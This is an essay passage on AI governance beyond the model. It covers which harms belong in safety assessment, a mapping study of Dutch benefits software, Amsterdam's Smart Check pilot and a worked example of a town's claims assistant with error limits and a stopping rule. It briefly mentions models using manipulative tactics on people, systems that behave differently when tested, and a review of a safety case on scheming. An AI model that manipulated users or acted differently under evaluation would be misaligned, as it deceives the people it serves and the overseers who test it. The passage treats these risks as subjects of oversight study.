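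The model changed beliefs and behaviour. The results differed between subjects and countries, and how often the model used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict their success. For ethical reasons the experiments could not cause serious harm. Akbulut and colleagues point out that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society, but an experiment like theirs cannot show whether they do.

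Expert judgement can fill some gaps. For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, more than 270 experts estimated how severe the harm from various AI risks might be and how likely a catastrophe was. Such estimates help rank risks, but they are opinions and should not be treated like accident statistics.

Leveson's answer is to use different methods. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson argues that bow-tie diagrams and other traditional tools focus mainly on component failures and miss much even in physical systems. At one fertiliser plant, an experienced team using an older method recommended 436 actions but missed a problem with a gas valve that contributed to a fire. In STPA, stakeholders choose the losses, which may include anything they find "unacceptable", according to the *STPA Handbook* definition that the Eclipse Foundation reproduces.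 Leveson also judges risk by how well the controls can keep a system within its limits, so the analyst does not need a probability, which was one of the four requirements. An analyst of polarisation would still have to name a hazardous state and a controller able to prevent it.

### Who draws the line

The 2025 framework also dropped persuasion from its list of risks. OpenAI said many of the problems needed "solutions at a systemic or societal level" and that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the removal, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the company was downgrading and excluding key risks. A developer that leaves out a risk avoids the cost of testing for it and never has to delay a product because of the result.

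European rules then restored manipulation to the list of risks to be assessed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the EU's Code of Practice requires developers to estimate the likelihood and severity of the risks they identify and decide whether these are acceptable. The risks to consider include threats to fundamental rights and democratic processes, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Fearnley and colleagues consider this kind of assessment intractable.

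OpenAI's response gives them some support. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how it meets such rules, sets out three tiers of danger for hacking, for weapons and for loss of control. OpenAI sets no tiers for manipulation and calls its approach there "exploratory". It prefers to monitor use after release, which is a fair way to find organised propaganda campaigns. But most of the tiers for loss of control are exploratory too, so the lack of a mature method cannot be the only reason manipulation has none.

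Developers can benefit from a narrow boundary on safety assessment, but this does not prove that the boundary is in the wrong place. Researchers who want funding and regulators who want more powers can also benefit from a wide one. The developers' interest is a reason to have someone else review what an assessment leaves out.

### Two separate questions

Society may need to deal with a harm even if safety assessment is the wrong tool. Albergotti's example illustrates this, because the United States polices discrimination at work through a different agency, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. A country can limit campaign spending without estimating any chatbot's effect on polarisation. The Dutch government ended the all-or-nothing rule by changing how it calculated the allowance, which required no risk score for the model.

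Fearnley and colleagues would call an AI system safe if it keeps physical and psychological harm acceptably low, and ethical only if it also avoids social, cultural, political and economic harm. (By these definitions, ethical systems are a subset of safe ones, although the paper describes the reverse.) Their objection therefore counts against including those four further kinds of harm in safety assessment, but it leaves open whether AI safety governance should extend to a system's whole sociotechnical environment.

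If the questions are separated, a harm removed from one list may never be added to another. When OpenAI dropped persuasion, it pointed to its support for state bills and for an industry standard on labelling the origin of content, but nobody had to show that these were enough.

### A test for the boundary

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness and AI safety, recommends defining the system, the specific risks and the relevant parts of the environment before deciding what a safety assessment should cover. The assessor can then use four questions to decide whether a particular harm belongs in the assessment.

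1. What observable event or state of the system would lead to the harm?
2. Is there enough evidence about likelihood or severity to choose between two designs or two ways of using the system?
3. Who will receive the result, and can they change anything that matters?
4. If the assessment leaves the harm out, which named body will deal with it?

A harm belongs in the assessment if the first three questions have answers. If only the second question has no answer, the assessor should still set limits on the dangerous state and monitor for it, so that the test doesn't exclude a possible catastrophe merely because it has never happened. If the first or third question has no answer, the harm belongs elsewhere, and the assessor should publish the answer to the fourth question, even if that answer is "nobody".

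| Harm | Event or state | Evidence | Who can act | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive reply to a distressed user | The reply | Tests and user reports | Developer | Developer's assessment |
| Biased shortlisting | Unequal rates for equal candidates | Comparison of rates | Developer and employer | Both their assessments |
| Manipulation of voters | Deceptive tactics in conversation | Partial, from trials | Developer | Developer's assessment, with monitoring |
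| Burnout among clinicians | Only hard cases left for staff | Staff surveys | Hospital | Hospital's assessment |
| Political polarisation | None agreed | Too weak to compare designs | No single body | Election law, media policy and research |

These answers divide the harms differently from *Risk of What?*. Biased shortlisting and the manipulation of voters are included in safety assessment even though they are systemic, and responsibility for burnout moves from the developer to the hospital. The answers can also change. If researchers found a feature of chatbots that reliably made users more hostile to their political opponents, polarisation would have an observable state and a developer able to remove it, and that part of the problem would belong in the developer's assessment.

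## What a framework for the whole environment would have to include

The boundary test sorts harms one at a time, but a town or hospital that uses an AI system also needs to know who should address them and how. Although no existing proposal provides a full framework for a system's environment, the proposals and the failures in Tempe, the Netherlands and elsewhere suggest that one should have nine parts.

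| Part | Who would do it | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Stated boundary and map of the system | Deployer, with the developer and outsiders | People who did not draw the map find few gaps in it |
| Named losses, including those of outsiders | Deployer, with people it could harm | Complaints rarely reveal a loss that nobody had listed |
| Duties with feedback at each layer | Staff, managers, regulators and legislators | Reports lead to changes that anyone can check |
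| Check that the deployer is ready | Someone who gains nothing from the launch | Staff catch errors that testers have planted |
| Appeal and redress | A body independent of the first decision | People with good cases win quickly, even without a lawyer |
| Capacity to defend and repair | Deployer, suppliers and public services | Timed drills and a shrinking backlog of repairs |
| Monitoring for change | Deployer and developer | The figures reveal a change before many people suffer from it |
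| Named owner of the whole | One senior person or body | The owner has overruled somebody |
| Rule for stopping | Owner, with limits agreed in advance | The system stopped when it crossed a limit |

The last column asks for results because an organisation can produce a map, a policy and a job title without making anyone safer.

### Five ways to divide the work

The proposals differ mainly in what they would govern. Kroll and colleagues concentrate on how organisations work day to day. They want records that connect each design decision to the reason for it, critics with enough influence to change a decision, and exercises that anticipate failure. In a premortem, for example, a team assumes that its project has already failed and lists possible reasons, which lets members voice doubts they would otherwise keep to themselves. Appointing an official critic is not enough, because in experiments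 a designated devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent was insincere or the rest of the team treated it as a formality.

Miles Brundage, in *Why We Need to Think Bigger in AI Policy (Literally)*, proposes assessing whole companies. A company has a legal identity, an organisation chart and policies that change slowly. Its products change constantly, and it can be arbitrary whether a version that uses more computing power counts as the same system. Outside assessors have limited time, so it makes sense to check whether a company follows its own safety policy, which applies to everything it makes. Brundage also raises "the Volkswagen problem", named after the carmaker whose vehicles behaved differently during emissions tests. An inspector who suspects this kind of deception cannot tell from the system alone whether the company has presented the real one.

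Stephen Casper's *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* gives most of the work to public institutions. Casper compares AI with nuclear technology, which reliably does what its users want but still leaves the world in danger of nuclear war. The paper therefore prioritizes government capacity, transparency and accountability, and preparation for disasters. One commenter replied that technical work is just as necessary, because the fact that some laboratories study dangerous viruses without adequate precautions is no reason to stop inventing better precautions. Another expected far more capable AI to transform institutions within a few decades, making today's institutional problems obsolete. That is a fair objection to the word "neverending", but a town that uses AI to decide benefit claims next year will still need an office to handle complaints.

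Another approach starts from one harm and identifies its causes. To reduce sexual images made without consent, a government would list everything that contributes to them, from training data to payment services, and assign each part of the response to whoever could do it best. Groups that work with victims could identify the images, dataset makers could remove them from training data, and websites could take down copies.

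The widest approach is to look for a safeguard on anything an AI might use. Fines, prison and embarrassment deter people but may not deter an AI agent, so a bank might require a person to approve every large transfer an agent requests. Many existing rules do assume a human wrongdoer, so the approach addresses a real problem. But it makes every object in society a candidate for a safeguard without making anyone responsible for choosing among them.

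| Approach | Who would act | Parts it helps with most | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kroll and colleagues on safety culture | Developers and deployers, under outside pressure | Losses, feedback, rehearsal, stopping | Which practices reduce harm, and by how much |
| Brundage on whole companies | AI companies and outside assessors | Ownership, monitoring | Readiness of the offices that use the products |
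| Casper on public institutions | Governments | Capacity to defend and repair | Duties for any particular system |
| Working back from one harm | Deployers, specialists and victims' groups | Map, losses, division of duties | When to stop |
| Safeguards on whatever AI can use | Everyone | Defence in several layers | Who is responsible, and where to begin |

These approaches are compatible, and a town would need parts of several. Brundage's assessors could examine the company that built the town's software, but someone else would have to examine the benefits office.

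### A map of one town's benefits software

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) reports a detailed trial of the mapping in the Netherlands. The researchers studied Avola, a program that helps caseworkers in an unnamed town decide who qualifies for welfare. Avola applies the written rules of benefits law, so it is easier to analyse than a trained model. The town describes it in a public algorithm register, along with 17 other systems in use. The researchers wanted to know how much of the surrounding system an outsider could reconstruct from the register entry.

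Eight people took part. Four worked for the town, two for a municipal ombudsman and two for campaigning organisations. The study had five stages:

1. The researchers interviewed the four municipal employees.
2. They drew a first map from the register, the interviews and internal documents.
3. The four outsiders discussed what they expected from a register.
4. Two employees and the four outsiders corrected the map in separate three-hour workshops. Each person marked up a large printed copy alone for 40 minutes, then compared notes with the others.
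5. The researchers merged the six maps into one and used it for an STPA hazard analysis.

The groups noticed different gaps. The campaigners added routes for complaints, including the data protection authority and the civil courts. They also asked who had carried out the town's risk assessments, and whether the results still applied to the current version of Avola. The employees added the town's aldermen, the politicians who approve or reject a system before use, relying on risk assessments from the staff. The ombudsman's staff added the least. One of them observed that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map.

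The hazard analysis led to four scenarios, which can follow one another. A government database holds an outdated record, and a caseworker who trusts Avola because it "implements the law" wrongly refuses a claim. The claimant's complaint goes to the caseworker responsible for the case. The town does not track error rates, so nobody notices that several complaints have the same cause or asks the supplier for a correction. The claimant then turns to the ombudsman, who finds that the town's documents mention "legal tests" of the software without describing them. Finally, campaigners consider going to court but cannot obtain evidence of how often Avola is wrong. The town's assessment described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them.

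An outsider could not have worked this out from the register, which recorded that the town had carried out two impact assessments but not what they found. The scenarios are hypothetical. The researchers saw no evidence in the assessment that Avola had violated anyone's rights, and they did not measure its errors. No claimants, caseworkers or developers took part. The ombudsman's staff doubted that a map of systems suited their work, which one described as being about "the human interest". The study is good evidence that people in different positions see different gaps, but it did not test whether a map leads to fewer wrongful refusals.

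Much richer organisations also leave out a system's surroundings. Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use, covering "internal deployment" of a Gemini model. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the reviewers had no full description of which teams would use the model, for what purposes or under what oversight. They could not tell whether "internal" meant all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees.

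### Losses and duties

A map of a system's environment is useful only if its makers know which losses they want to prevent. People who list these losses tend to forget the ones that fall on others. Kroll and colleagues recount that until the 1960s, the American car industry explained road safety in terms of road design, driver education and law enforcement, but not the car itself. The campaigner Ralph Nader argued for counting the pedestrians a car hits and the "second collision", in which passengers strike the inside of their own vehicle. In a benefits office, the equivalent people are claimants' children and the relatives who lend claimants money. Asking such people is the obvious remedy, but Kroll and colleagues cite research which found that AI companies usually start consultation late and rarely include affected people who aren't users.

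*The Social Responsibility Stack* expresses the idea of duties with feedback in two equations from control theory. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (2025) treats the software, its interface and the behaviour of the people around it as a single state, x, which changes from one review to the next:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, wₜ)

yₜ = h(xₜ) + vₜ

Here u is whatever the overseers do, w is a disturbance such as a new law or an attack, y is what the overseers observe, and v is the error in their observation. They try to keep x within agreed limits and act when y suggests that x is approaching a limit. Nobody could write out f for a real benefits office, so the equations serve only as a checklist. A regulator that collects reports but never acts on them has y without u. The Dutch ministers who ordered strict recovery of childcare allowances were able to act (u), but too little of y reached them.

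### Readiness and appeal

A deployer is ready if its staff can use the system, notice its mistakes and keep it working. *When Openness Fails* (Paris and Rismani, 2025) makes a similar point about models that anyone may download. It imagines an organisation that publishes a language model for speakers of a minority dialect. The licence lets the community adapt the model, but the community may lack the computers or expertise to do so, or the money to maintain it for years. Likewise, a town that buys a benefits assistant may still be unable to use it well.

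Readiness is one of the four features of a setting that Terren wants the law to cover. The best evidence of readiness would come from a test in which somebody gives staff wrong recommendations and counts how many they reject. A signed form would be much weaker evidence. The town used Avola despite its own assessment, quoted in de Troya and colleagues' published interview questions, that instruments for monitoring, steering and accountability were "missing or still under development".

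As the childcare scandal showed, an appeal body needs to be independent of the office that made the decision and able to suspend the decision's effects. It should also count appeals by cause, because fifty successful appeals over the same error in reading payslips reveal a fault that the developer needs to know about.

### Repair, change and stopping

Project Glasswing's figures illustrate why a framework should measure how many problems are repaired rather than how many are found. Some software companies practise recovery through "chaos engineering", deliberately causing failures in a live service to see whether it keeps working. A benefits office could run a gentler test by switching off its AI system for a day and measuring the backlog.

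An office also needs to notice when its safeguards are outdated. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* proposes that safeguards match a model's abilities at all times. If the model outgrows them, the operator has to strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. The same should apply when staff leave or the law changes.

Monitoring fails if the people in charge can adjust the measure. At Silicon Valley Bank, an internal test showed that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to rising interest rates. The risk department responded by changing its model's assumptions, according to Kroll and colleagues, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later. Someone outside the department should therefore have to approve any change to how it calculates its figures.

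The owner is the person who must act when the figures are bad. Nobody can own a system's entire environment, which includes national law and other people's computers, but an owner can be responsible for everything the deployer can change and for warning the bodies that control the rest. The owner also needs the power to switch the system off, or they would be as powerless as Adele Wang's AI officer.

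A rule for stopping commits the owner before there is any pressure to continue. Error budgets, which internet firms use to limit downtime, work this way. Managers can usually override them, but Kroll and colleagues explain that firms deliberately make this difficult and require a review afterwards. Kroll and colleagues also distinguish between letting employees raise a concern and agreeing beforehand that a certain concern will be decisive.

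The framework should include the option of not building or using a system at all. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* addresses how to control more capable systems if they exist, and leaves aside whether anyone should train or deploy them. That limit is reasonable for an engineering method, but a town that used only such methods could buy a program it shouldn't have, even if it then controlled the program carefully.

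In 2023 Amsterdam tried out Smart Check, an algorithm that used 15 pieces of data to select welfare applications for investigation. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry describes several impact assessments, training for staff not to over-rely on the algorithm, and the involvement of three employees before a final decision on a selected application. The city's tests suggested that the algorithm treated most groups more equally than staff did. But according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of a press investigation, some biases remained when the city used it on real applications, including one against women, and the city scrapped it.

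Stopping was easier because the city had called the project a pilot and promised to decide at the end whether the new method was better. Its register entry now marks the tool as out of use, but still lists the expected advantages and omits the pilot's result, the information another town would most need.

### A town adopts an assistant for benefit claims

Suppose a town buys an AI assistant that reads benefit claims and drafts a recommendation for a caseworker, who makes the decision. Suppose also that the office handles 300 claims a month and refuses about 60.

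Before launch, the council makes the head of the benefits office the owner, with power to switch off the assistant without asking anyone. The owner draws the map with two caseworkers, the supplier, a debt adviser and two former claimants. They draw the boundary around what the town can change, including staffing, forms and the supplier's contract. National benefits law is outside it, but they agree to watch for changes.

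A caseworker points out that staff have to write a justification when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. The owner changes the procedure so that every refusal of a claim needs a written reason. The list of losses had contained only wrong decisions and leaked data. The former claimants add eviction while a claimant waits for an answer and debt among relatives who help out.

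An inspector from a neighbouring town then tests the office with 40 old claims, each with a deliberately wrong recommendation. The caseworkers notice 22 of the errors. The owner postpones the launch by a month and has the software hide its recommendation until the caseworker has recorded a provisional view. In a second test with new claims, they notice 34.

**The limit.** For three months before the launch, a second officer rechecks every refusal and finds that about 3 in 60 are wrong. After the launch, the officer keeps checking each refusal before the letter goes out, without seeing what the assistant recommended. The council and the owner agree to switch off the assistant if the officer finds 8 or more wrong refusals in a month. The owner can override this rule only by explaining the decision to the council in public.

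If the true error rate stays at 5 per cent, chance alone will produce 8 or more errors in about 1 month in 100, or once in eight years. If a fault triples the rate to 15 per cent, the monthly count has a 70 per cent chance of reaching the limit of 8 in the first month and a 90 per cent chance of doing so within two.

In the seventh month, parliament changes how benefits law treats holiday pay. The supplier is slow to update the assistant, which counts a single payment as if the claimant received it every month. Caseworkers know about the new law but trust the assistant's income totals. The second officer finds 9 wrong refusals. The model has not changed since the town tested it before launch and would pass the same tests again, so only someone watching the law or the decisions could have noticed the problem.

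The owner switches off the assistant. Caseworkers return to the manual procedure, which they have practised one day a month. The supplier must warn its other customers within two days, and takes two weeks to fix the software. Before restarting it, the office runs the new version on old claims and reopens every refusal made since the law changed.

One claimant has already received a refusal letter because the second officer also missed the error. She appeals to a regional panel, and the town pays her a provisional allowance until the panel decides. The panel records the cause and reports it to the owner and the supplier.

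If the office had relied on an annual review instead, the fault could have gone unnoticed for a year and added 72 wrongful refusals. The example favors the framework, because the fault produced the type of error that the second officer was looking for. If the assistant's questions had discouraged people from applying, those people would not have appeared among the refusals. The debt adviser might have noticed the problem, which is a reason to keep outsiders involved after the launch.

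### What the safeguards cost

The assistant saves 20 minutes on each claim, and the safeguards use up most of that time.

| | Hours a month |
|---|---|
| Saved on 300 claims | 100 |
| Rechecking 60 refusals, at 40 minutes each | −40 |
| Owner's monitoring and reports | −15 |
| Appeals | −10 |
| One day's practice without the assistant | −5 |
| Left over | 30 |

The table leaves out the price of the software, the work before launch and the two weeks without the assistant. A town that bought the assistant to save money might well lose money. Some of the cost is not really due to AI, though, because the second officer also catches the three wrong refusals a month that the office was making before it had the assistant.

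The recheck is the most expensive safeguard, so a finance director would cut it first. If the officer checked only 15 refusals a month, the town would save 30 hours, but the other 45 letters would go out unchecked. The town would still formally have monitoring and a rule for stopping. However, with the limit set at 4 errors to keep false alarms rare, the check would have only an 18 per cent chance of detecting a tripled error rate in the first month.

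Real towns can lack expertise and other resources as well as time. The town that de Troya and colleagues studied didn't have the capacity to involve citizens and campaigners in its impact assessment, and an employee suggested that it also lacked the expertise or resources to complete the assessment properly. Amsterdam could afford more. It invested "a vast amount of time and money" in Smart Check, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, but still ended up with a tool it could not use. The money was well spent if it prevented unfair investigations, but few small towns could do the same.

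A hundred towns that use the same assistant could share the work of checking it. One national team could test the model, follow changes in the law and combine the error counts, so that each town has to check only what differs locally, mainly its staff and procedures. But this requires a competent national team, and legislation will not produce one where a government is short of qualified people.

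Paperwork is the burden that supporters of a wide scope most easily overlook. Kroll and colleagues warn that documentation can become what the accounting scholar Michael Power called "expensive but meaningless rituals", and that having many irrelevant or incorrect documents can be worse than having none. There are many competing standards for documenting AI systems but little research on whether they improve safety. But de Troya and colleagues cite research suggesting that even box-ticking can have some use, because filling in a register makes an organisation take stock of its algorithms and their risks.

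A framework with nine parts could easily produce nine forms. One precaution is to require that each document be written for a named decision, and to drop any document that nobody has used in a decision for a year. Records for investigating accidents would need an exception, since people may not open them until something goes wrong. A one-page map of the town's assistant could be enough if caseworkers and claimants had corrected it.

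The full list also depends on the law being able to reach the deployer. When a criminal uses a downloaded model, the useful parts are the capacity to defend and repair, redress for victims, and a rule requiring the developer to decide before release what would be too dangerous to publish.

A town that can afford only some of the parts should probably begin with an owner who can switch off the assistant, a recheck of refusals, a limit on errors and an independent appeal. These need little new law and would have caught the fault in the example. If even these are too expensive, the town can keep deciding claims by hand, but it should still measure its error rate.
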